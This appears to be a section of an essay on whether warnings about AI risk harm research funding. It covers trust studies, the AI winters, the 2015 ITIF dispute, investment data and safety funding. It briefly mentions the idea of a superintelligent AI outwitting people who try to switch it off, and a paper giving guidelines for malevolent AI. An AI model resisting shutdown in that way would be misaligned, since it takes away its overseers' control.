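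Both experiments show what happens when a scientist who is already raising a problem recommends a policy. Every version of Dr. Wilson's opinion piece described a danger, and even the mildest Facebook post reported rising carbon dioxide, so neither experiment measures how warning the public affects a scientist's credibility compared with keeping quiet.

van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern*, came closer to testing the warning itself. They showed 882 Americans a blog post in which a "Professor Wilson" was optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the future of the planet. The pessimistic professor wrote that he was "extremely scared". Some versions also included a story about his family in a heat wave. Neither the emotion nor the story significantly reduced his credibility, and it rose only when the two matched. The neutral professor still asked whether humanity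 could limit the danger, so this too was a test of tone.

Some studies are less encouraging. Van Eck and van der Meer cite earlier work in which advocacy left trust intact but made scientists seem less objective, and other work in which scientists' reputation suffered when they presented a policy as something people must do. Taking sides in party politics seems to hurt credibility more. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and in a later study of 4,260 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who were told trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles about Covid-19 vaccines fell by 38%.

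Scientists can apparently describe a danger, sound frightened and ask for action without losing much credibility. They lose more when the audience dislikes the proposed remedy or thinks they belong to the other side. For people who warn about AI, calling for a ban is therefore riskier to their reputation than describing what might go wrong.

### More sharing, less effort

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. They compared 11 messages or exercises about climate change with a control group and measured belief, support for climate policies, willingness to share information online and effort on a tedious task. People searched pages of numbers for ones that fitted a rule, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each completed page, up to eight trees per person.

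Most effects were small. The best exercise for increasing belief in climate change raised it by 2.3%, and the best one for increasing policy support, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, raised it by 2.6%. A gloomy message about the consequences of warming increased sharing by 12%, more than any other. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that the same message reduced tree planting and, among skeptics, support for climate policies.

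These results are compatible because the two actions take very different amounts of effort. Sharing an alarming post takes a second, and alarm makes the news feel worth passing on. Searching for numbers takes several minutes and makes sense only if a few trees might help. Members of the team suggested in an article for Resilience that people who feel doomed may stop trying. A more mundane explanation is that some volunteers had already spent time on an upsetting message and wanted to finish.

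The experiment's main lesson for the funding argument is that attention is a poor guide to what people will do. A frightening statement about AI could spread widely without changing how many people cancel a subscription or write to a legislator. The experiment didn't measure what people thought of scientists.

### What people want scientists to do

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people carried out between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists highest for competence and lowest for openness. Only 42% thought scientists pay attention to other people's views.

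Respondents mostly wanted scientists to take part in public life, and 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 19% disagreed that they should communicate their findings to politicians. But about a quarter of respondents chose the middle of the scale on questions like these, so support for advocacy was probably closer to half than to three-quarters.

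People who already trusted scientists were the most eager for them to get involved. In the United States, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, though in most countries Cologna and colleagues found no clear link between trust and politics. The questions were also about scientists in general, and someone who wants medical researchers to advise the government may not want an AI researcher to call for a moratorium.

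### Scientists who say too little

If the public is this tolerant, scientists may be too cautious. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports that they fear both that the public will stop trusting science and that their colleagues will stop believing they can be objective. The experiments with Dr. Wilson offer some reassurance about the first fear, but they didn't test the second because his audience was the general public.

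In 2007, James Hansen called the resulting caution "scientific reticence," using sea level as his example. The IPCC had just projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. The figure excluded any rapid acceleration of the ice sheets because scientists couldn't yet model it well. Hansen thought many specialists were privately much more worried. To show what the projection might be missing, he supposed that melting ice sheets added 1 centimeter to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount doubled every decade. By 2095 they would have added about 5 meters in total.

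Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for the same habit across climate science. They compared earlier projections with what had happened and concluded that scientists had been too conservative about several important effects, including sea level rise. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and try not to seem emotional, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a less alarming one.

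The evidence is mixed, though. The temperature forecasts that Supran and colleagues examined were close to right on average, with no general tendency to be too low. On sea level, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 if emissions are very high. That range is well above the 2007 projection, which supports Hansen's complaint, but far below his 5 meters. However, the IPCC said it couldn't rule out a larger rise from unstable ice sheets.

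Scientists' reticence can do harm that surveys of trust don't measure. If a scientist predicts 50 centimeters of sea level rise and the sea rises a meter, the scientist may keep everyone's respect, but a city that relied on the prediction will have built its sea wall too low.

### When the danger doesn't come

A scientist who gives a correct warning can still look wrong. If a scientist correctly says that a danger has a 10% chance of happening, nine times out of ten it won't happen, and some people will remember the warning as a false alarm.

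Weather forecasters have the best data on this, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This suggests that people who have heard too many false alarms stop taking shelter.

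JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People believed tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses about false alarms were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate also didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter. But the older study measured deaths, which are stronger evidence than what people say they would do, so it still deserves some weight.

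In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used overnight forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often, though the effect was fairly small. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more than slightly reducing false alarms. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought forecasters often missed tornadoes also trusted them less. Forecasters who stay silent therefore run a similar risk to their reputation if the danger turns out to be real.

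A single failed warning can damage scientists' credibility when it leads to harmful action. In 1976 American health officials warned that a new swine flu might cause a pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and several hundred of those people developed a rare form of paralysis. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control and had pushed for the program, lost his job within months. The injuries probably damaged the program's reputation more than the mistaken forecast did, since people might have forgiven a vaccine that was merely unnecessary.

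These cases are an imperfect guide to warnings about AI. People can check a tornado warning within an hour and a flu warning within a year, so forecasters build up a record. A warning that AI may cause a catastrophe within decades can go a long time without being proved right or wrong.

### Trust and budgets

These experiments measured trust through surveys, and none of them measured grants, appropriations or investments. An average rating of 5.4 instead of 5.8 for Dr. Wilson therefore doesn't show a loss of funding.

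Researchers often assume that public trust affects science funding. Cologna and colleagues write that trust "facilitates government spending on research", and the co-author makes a similar claim in The Conversation, but neither piece tests it. Recent American figures don't show an obvious connection. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Over roughly the same period, the National Science Foundation's budget rose from about $8.3 billion to $9.9 billion, which roughly kept up with inflation. Confidence had recovered slightly, to 76%, by October 2024, but the following spring the White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half. These figures cover only a few years in one country, so they can't rule out a slow effect.

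Average trust may also be the wrong measure, because the public doesn't set research budgets. Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small distrustful minority can affect policy if it includes people in power. The 2009 emails reduced trust mostly among conservatives, whose party later controlled the White House and Congress. A loss of trust that barely changes the national average could therefore still affect research budgets a lot, though this is an inference and nobody has traced that loss to a particular cut.

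Scientists' credibility with their peers matters too, since other scientists review most grant applications. John Mercer, a glaciologist, warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen recalled that colleagues who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, and that scientists who urged caution did better at getting research money. He admitted that warnings might have helped the field's funding as a whole, but was sure they hadn't helped Mercer. This is one man's recollection, and Hansen had lost a grant himself after his 1981 paper. But if he was right, a warning can bring money to a field and still hurt the career of the person who gives it.

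## How the argument arose in AI, 1973 to 2019

AI researchers lost much of their funding twice in the twentieth century, both times because funders decided that the field had promised too much, not because anyone had warned of danger. The experience made researchers nervous about dramatic claims of any kind. When famous people began saying in 2014 that AI might end the human race, some of the field's defenders answered that such talk harms funding.

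### What the AI winters taught researchers

Warnings about AI are almost as old as the field. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 radio talk that machines might come to think better than people. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if people couldn't interfere with a machine, they should be quite sure they had given it the right purpose. Neither warning visibly harmed the field, and within a few years of Wiener's article the US Defense Department's research agency was funding AI on a large scale.

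British AI research lost funding in the 1970s because researchers had promised more than they delivered. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who didn't work on AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report he wrote that no part of it had yet produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among 10 actions at each step, it has 1,000 possible plans for 3 steps but 10 billion for 10 steps, so a method that solves a toy puzzle can be useless on a real problem. The council cut its support, and sizeable AI research continued at only a few British universities.

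Lighthill also mentioned letters from respected scientists who expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to check how earlier predictions had turned out. So he did bring up superintelligence in the report that cost British researchers their funding, but as an example of the field's boasting.

Funding returned in the early 1980s, partly because Japan announced an ambitious computing program and other governments didn't want to fall behind. Companies bought expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, and special computers to run them. The systems were expensive to maintain and handled unusual cases badly. Ordinary computers also became fast enough to replace the special ones, whose market collapsed in 1987. The Defense Department's research agency soon cut AI projects too.

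Researchers had expected this. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the term comes from a public debate in 1984 at the field's main American conference. The article describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism starts among researchers, spreads to the press and then leads to funding cuts. Anyone who believed pessimism spread this way had a reason to pay attention to what colleagues said in public.

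A warning that a superintelligent machine might outwit the people trying to switch it off also implies that engineers might build one that clever. An official who remembered Lighthill's 1973 report would hear the same forecast that Lighthill had mocked. If the machine never appeared, the field would have broken another promise, even though this time it had predicted something nobody wanted.

The AI winters are poor evidence for the funding argument, though. Funders left because they stopped believing AI would be powerful. A funder who fears AI believes it will be powerful, and might want to pay for more research or for a share of the profits.

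### The 2009 panel

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on the field's long-term future at Asilomar, where biologists had debated gene splicing in 1975. The AI researchers were much less worried than the biologists had been. Yampolskiy quotes them as being skeptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

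The panel recommended outreach to tell people that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and teach outsiders about the promise of AI. Yampolskiy thought the advice was biased and suggested rewriting it.

The recommendation doesn't mention money. It was meant to reassure people, but the panel seems to have believed what it wanted scientists to tell them, and the evidence doesn't suggest that anyone was hiding a fear. The panel also saw value in research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems.

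Russell had met the same lack of interest in the late 1990s, when he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". He recalled in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that it left him thinking most of his colleagues didn't want to discuss where AI was heading. He also said that some of them took any claim of risk as an attack on the field by people who feared technology.

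### The quarrel of 2015

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long argument that superintelligent machines could be catastrophic. That October Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. By the following summer, Russell was describing months of "dire warnings" in the news, in a lecture summary that Krakovna (2015) published as *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*.

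Researchers who organized around AI risk were usually milder. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had helped found, published an open letter asking for research to make AI safe and beneficial. The accompanying agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), began with AI's "unprecedented benefits" before mentioning pitfalls. But newspapers preferred more alarming language and images. Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit working on AI safety, complained that he could hardly appear in an article without two pictures of the Terminator.

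Soares said this on June 30, 2015, at a panel in Washington hosted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors faster technological progress. According to InsideSources, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said the country should double or triple AI research and that apocalyptic talk worked against that. He scolded the other panelists for suggesting to policymakers that everyone could die. Soares replied that even a 5% chance of human extinction would be an enormous problem.

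The panelists disagreed about the effects of talking about AI risk, but none of them wanted less AI research. Medill's *Super intelligent computers threat or treasure* (2015) reports that Russell thought the government should keep funding it. Soares said he wasn't asking anyone to stop, and FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* quotes him contrasting the billions of dollars spent each year on making AI more capable with the very little time spent on safety. In ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed that safety work should begin immediately, but warned that "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funding or cause a backlash.

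The dispute became nastier in December, when ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms in the early 1800s. The nine other nominees included campaigners against autonomous weapons and a group opposed to genetically modified food. In the accompanying report, as quoted by Gizmodo, Atkinson wrote that the campaign against AI "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money spent on controlling AI.

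That exception made Atkinson's position narrower than his opponents described. Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, summarized ITIF as claiming that studying long-term safety was itself counterproductive and might reduce funding. Atkinson's complaint was about frightening publicity, though he gave them some excuse for misreading him by also calling it premature to worry about machines he thought were closer to a century away than a decade.

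The alarmists won the award in January 2016 with 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) argued that needless panic could discourage "more robust public and private investment", and Atkinson said that science-fiction scenarios frightened policymakers. He admitted the irony that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity, called the whole exercise "dumb" and reported that ITIF had given the previous year's main award to state governments that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

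Russell and Tegmark replied that safety research was meant to let AI research continue, and that bans on biological and chemical weapons hadn't stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing. The second point is a fair answer to the worry about banning autonomous weapons, but most biologists had never worked on weapons and had little to lose from a ban. They also suggested that a local failure could damage public confidence and slow research, and gave the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading contributed to a brief plunge in American share prices. The example is weak support, since trading firms went on using the programs.

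Their best point was that during two years of increasingly heated debate, the field had received more investment than ever before. There was no obvious sign that the warnings were reducing funding. Record investment can't refute ITIF's weaker claim, that investment would have grown even faster without the panic, but Atkinson named no agency or company that had cut its spending on AI because of Hawking or Musk.

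### Keeping it quiet

The senior researchers complained to Yampolskiy's colleagues in private, probably about *Unethical Research*, in which Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) gave general guidelines for creating a malevolent AI. They reasoned that computer security improves because experts publish attacks as well as defenses, and that nobody had yet done the same for AI built to do harm. If this is the right paper, Yampolskiy was describing a reaction to his own work.

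The complaint he reports was about the field's development and funding, not about the paper helping criminals. He mentions no threat against anyone, and the paper came out.

"Keep it Quiet" is an entry of only a few sentences in Yampolskiy's 2021 catalog of objections. The advice covers the abilities of advanced AI as well as its dangers, so a researcher who followed it would also avoid promising too much. Yampolskiy files the entry under "biased objections", next to the complaint that safety work slows projects down, and mentions a related concern about the field's reputation. He answers most of the objections in the catalog, but not this one.

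One of the objections he left for later is a more personal version of the argument: "I don't want to make important AI researchers angry at me". Someone can have this fear without believing that Congress will cut the AI budget, because senior colleagues review grant applications and sit on hiring committees. John Mercer's experience with the West Antarctic ice sheet suggests that the fear is reasonable. It is also much harder to study than the public argument, because people who stay quiet to protect their careers rarely say so.

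### Russell's answer

Russell published his reply in a 2017 book chapter, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The full reply is "See nuclear power, tobacco, global warming." The slide he showed that January also listed genetically modified organisms. He doesn't explain in the chapter why he left them out, but Europe's experience with modified crops fits his opponents' argument better than his own, since public fear did drive research money away there.

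Of the three remaining precedents, only nuclear power is a case in which an industry plausibly stopped growing because of risks it had neglected. Cigarette and oil companies stayed very profitable for decades while they denied the dangers of their products, so their example is mainly moral rather than financial.

Russell gives the reasoning a few paragraphs earlier, in answer to people who say that "doom-and-gloom" ignores the benefits of AI. He writes that the benefits of nuclear power largely failed to appear because people paid too little attention to containment risks at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He is wrong about Three Mile Island, where the containment building worked and very little radiation escaped, but closer to the truth about Chernobyl, whose reactor had no containment building.

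He also describes another precedent inaccurately. To show that scientists can control research, he writes that molecular biologists decided at Asilomar in 1975 not to genetically engineer humans. That meeting was about laboratory safety, and the participants voted to resume most of their experiments.

In his October 2019 article, adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell made the general argument more carefully. Mark Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook, had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell answered that this was backwards. If AI had no benefits, nobody would build it and there would be no danger to discuss, and "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits." In this view, the field's budget depends on making AI safe.

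Russell's "no benefits" is true of the accident that worries him most, an AI killing everyone, because nobody would be left to benefit. It is too strong if he means that any accident would end the field, since France got most of its electricity from nuclear reactors long after Chernobyl.

### Would more talk have saved nuclear power?

Russell may be right that the accidents badly hurt the nuclear industry, although new construction had been falling for years before the first one. Even if he is, talking about the risks could have saved the industry only if it had prevented an accident.

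The United States argued in public about reactor safety for most of the 1970s, but this didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island because people were paying attention to the wrong problem. The emergency cooling hearings were mainly about a large pipe breaking, and the accident began with a small leak through a stuck valve. Rasmussen's 1975 study had identified small leaks as an important source of risk, but regulators went on concentrating on large ones.

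The letter to customers that Bert Dunn had asked for a year earlier would have helped most. This suggests a third option besides silence and public warning, which is for engineers to report dangers to one another and fix them.

The break-even calculation at the start can include private reporting, again with invented numbers. Silence kept 82% of funding on average, and open discussion kept 91% before subtracting any funding lost because of the warnings. If private reporting lowers the chance of an accident from 30% to 20%, compared with 15% for open discussion, it keeps 88% of funding (1 − 0.2 × 0.6). Open discussion then keeps more than private reporting only if the warnings reduce funding by less than about 3.3%, whereas the limit was 9.9% when the alternative was silence.

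The best reply on Russell's behalf is that private warnings tend to fail, as Dunn's and the tsunami calculation at TEPCO did. People inside a company can easily ignore an engineer when nobody outside is asking questions. The Atomic Energy Commission spent much more on safety research after its embarrassing hearings than before. If private reporting hardly lowers the risk by itself, the threshold moves back toward 9.9%.

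Russell's remark in 2014 that society will only tolerate advanced AI "if it is seen as safe" has the same gap, since people may see a technology as safe because engineers made it safe or because a public relations department said it was. The Atomic Energy Commission also believed that the public had to see reactors as safe, and it hid its accident estimates. Russell obviously wants AI to be safe, but his remark gives an executive who cares only about the next few years no reason to prefer making it safe over making it look safe.

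### Doubt that protects profits and doubt that protects a field

If the funding argument influences what people say, some of the doubt they express in public about AI risk may not be sincere. In 2018, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, called doubt "intellectual" when the speaker wants to understand the question better and "politicized" when the speaker wants something else. One person can have both motives at once.

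Baum then described two kinds of politicized skepticism. A company may deny a risk to keep selling a profitable product without new rules, as cigarette makers did. Researchers may deny a risk to protect the reputation and funding of their field. He thought the second kind was rarer and less well documented, though he saw hints of it in the dispute over Drexler's nanotechnology.

Baum expected companies to stress that superintelligence would be safe, or that their own designs were safer than their rivals'. He thought academics with a reputation to protect would be more likely to say that it was impossible.

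A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of the field, fits the academic pattern. Its panel wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell noticed that the panel gave no evidence and suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against outsiders. He found it odd to defend a field by saying that it would never reach its goal. That defence is easier to understand from people who remembered the AI winters, when the field had suffered for claiming too much.

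The same sentence could also express honest doubt, as could most of what Baum collected. He thought some academics might be playing down superintelligence to protect their field, and that technology executives such as Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. But he found nothing like the tobacco campaign. Skeptics weren't buying advertisements and rarely attacked the scientists who disagreed with them, and much of the argument took place in academic journals. Of 45 projects trying to build AI with general abilities, only two were dismissive of the risks. He also pointed out that a booming field has less need to defend itself, so the motive to protect the field was probably weaker in 2018 than it would be in another AI winter.

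Baum still thought such a campaign could work unusually well in AI, because the scientists who knew most about the technology were also building it, as if tobacco farmers had run cancer research. Some of the companies involved also ran the search engines and social networks where people would read about the subject.

He added that a company might do the opposite and express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. Others had already accused Musk of warning about AI to increase sales or to win a race against competitors. In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that Musk had given $10 million for safety research two years before anyone made the second accusation. The gift is decent evidence that he was worried, but he could also have wanted to beat his competitors.

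### What happened to the money

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015 for grants to researchers. That July, the institute distributed about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift could have funded both for about five years.

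Other money followed, and the largest amounts went to an organization that builds AI as well as studying its safety.

| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute, for safety research | $10 million |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust, a British charity | A new center at Cambridge on the future of AI | about $15 million |
| December 2015 | Musk and other backers | OpenAI | $1 billion (pledged) |
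| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's new center at Berkeley | about $5.6 million |
| July 2019 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $1 billion |

Russell and Tegmark called the OpenAI pledge "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history" less than two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to spend a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. The company later said that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, together about an eighth of the pledge.

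OpenAI's founders set it up partly out of fear. Musk worried about what advanced AI would do and didn't trust Google to control it, so he helped fund a competitor. Fear can therefore lead people to fund AI, rather than withhold money as the funding argument assumes. A rich person who thinks that someone will build a dangerous machine anyway may prefer to own the laboratory.

Russell's career also counts against the argument. He was one of the most prominent people warning about AI, and he got a new research center. But he was already a famous professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and philanthropists who shared his worries paid for most of the center. A junior researcher applying to an ordinary government program might have done much worse.

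Public funding also continued. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, by the White House's count. In September 2018 the Defense Department's research agency, which had cut AI projects during the second AI winter, announced that it would invest up to $2 billion in the field over several years.

Private investment grew much faster. The 2019 edition of the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford, reported that AI startups worldwide raised $1.3 billion in 2010, more than $40 billion in 2018, and $37 billion in 2019 by early November. These figures don't include the heavy spending by large technology companies on their own research.

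If the warnings had scared away a tenth of the money for startups in 2018, the total would otherwise have been about $45 billion, and nobody could have seen the difference in the trend. The boom had an obvious cause, since neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech and images from about 2012. The figures do rule out the collapse that Atkinson warned about.

At the end of the decade, people who worried about AI funding mostly worried, again, that the technology would disappoint. Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* (2021) quotes Michael Littman, who led the next AI100 report, as saying that the field had "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter" in the previous five years. The magazine used "winter" to mean cuts after the technology failed to meet expectations. Littman's colleague Russ Altman described executives who by then feared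 lacking an AI strategy. He said that every biotechnology company's chief executive, including some who couldn't spell AI, was demanding one.

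## Extinction warnings and the investment boom, 2020 to 2025

The warnings of 2023 reached far more people than those of 2015, and some came from the companies building the technology. Private investment in AI more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that warnings don't frighten investors away, but the success of ChatGPT makes the increase hard to interpret. The people who gave the warnings also made some powerful enemies.

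### Three statements

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter. No major laboratory announced a pause.

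That May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't propose any policy, so people who disagreed about remedies could sign it.

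In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed, but the heads of the three companies did not.

### Investment after the warnings

The private investment figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and cover venture capital and similar deals. Stanford's investment data leave out listed companies, internal research, capital spending and public money, according to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026). The table therefore adds capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which is rounded from their accounts and includes leased equipment.

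| Year | Private investment in AI ($ billion) | Capital spending by the four firms ($ billion) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73.8 | about 100 | |
| 2021 | 145.4 | about 130 | |
| 2022 | 113.0 | about 155 | ChatGPT launch (November) |
| 2023 | 104.3 | about 155 | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) |
| 2024 | 151.5 | about 250 | |
| 2025 | 344.7 | about 410 | Superintelligence statement (October) |

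The two columns shouldn't be added together, because AI startups spend much of what they raise on renting the big firms' computers. Some of the capital spending went on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. For Google, the table uses the roughly $91 billion in capital spending that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2025, rather than Stanford HAI's figure of more than $150 billion.

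Private investment in AI fell by 22% in 2022, as interest rates rose, and by another 8% in 2023, the year of the first two statements. Venture funding for startups of every kind fell much more in 2023, by 38%, according to the data company Crunchbase, so the fall in AI investment that year is weak support for the funding argument. Stanford's 2024 edition also found that private investment in generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images and that had prompted the pause letter, grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion.

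A few very large deals account for much of the growth in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March made up 12% of the year's total, and 28 deals exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024. The October statement came too late to have much effect on the 2025 total.

### Why the boom settles so little

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in the company. Because of ChatGPT, investors came to believe that people would pay for AI, and many researchers concluded that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought.

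*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers critics who say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment and faster development then made people more worried. By the same reasoning, the boom doesn't show that warnings are harmless. If warnings had scared away 15% of the money in 2025, the total without them would have been about $405 billion, but a boom would still have followed the warnings.

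Investors put $13 billion into Anthropic in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement and often spoke about the dangers of AI. They almost certainly knew about the warnings, so they either discounted them or thought the likely profits were worth the risk. Their decision doesn't show how more nervous investors behaved.

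Private AI investment grew by 7% in Europe in 2025, compared with 160% in the United States. The European Union had passed a broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. But the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and much of it deals with ordinary problems such as biased hiring software. The case is therefore only a little like that of modified crops, where fear did damage by leading to regulation. American companies were already raising more than five times as much as European ones in 2024, and the gap widened mainly because the United States had the companies that could attract the largest deals. Generative AI raised $163.6 billion there in 2025 and only $3.2 billion in Europe.

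Robert Atkinson worried about government funding in 2015, but it now matters much less to the field as a whole. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year, while American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. The warnings also did not turn the White House against AI research. In 2025 it proposed deep cuts to the National Science Foundation but asked to keep AI research at its existing level.

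### Money for safety research

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. Philanthropists alone now give many times that. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. One new organization, Resolution, is getting $160 million for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

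The table combines Coefficient's own figures with those for other funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | about 50 |
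| Total | about 500 | about 1,800 |

These totals are rough. Some funders give to one another, so the table counts some money twice, and many of the figures are guesses from public information. The bulletin's own estimate for Coefficient in 2025, for example, is $400 million.

Governments spend less. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after the pause letter. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and is now called the AI Security Institute. DSIT, the British science department, has allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the same four-year total of £240 million. A flat budget will buy less each year as prices rise, but this is a long commitment for such a new body. The institute tests leading systems before release and has provided more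 than £15 million in research grants. Its American counterpart started with much less, up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2024.

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and their promises are an unreliable guide to that spending. In July 2023, weeks after its chief executive signed the extinction statement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

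Even with these gaps, safety research is clearly a tiny part of AI spending. Philanthropists gave about $500 million in 2025, or about 15 cents for every $100 of private investment in AI. That figure leaves out company safety teams, which would raise it, perhaps by a lot, and capital spending, which would lower it. The share isn't obviously growing. Coefficient gave $1.11 for every $1,000 of private AI investment in 2024 and $1.02 in 2025, because investment grew slightly faster than its grants.

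Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. Its climate total of $9 billion to $15 billion implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with the table's total of about $500 million a year later, so the two sources probably count different things.

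It's not clear how much of this money the warnings attracted. Coefficient attributes its recent increase to rapid progress in AI, fast-growing revenue at the leading companies and a growing belief that very powerful systems may arrive within a few years. Its staff had been worried about AI for a decade and didn't need an open letter to persuade them. The worst known shock to safety funding also had nothing to do with warnings. It came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the large charitable fund it had been financing disappeared. Public statements may have done more for the British institute, because ministers were reacting to a sudden public debate, which ChatGPT had also helped to start.

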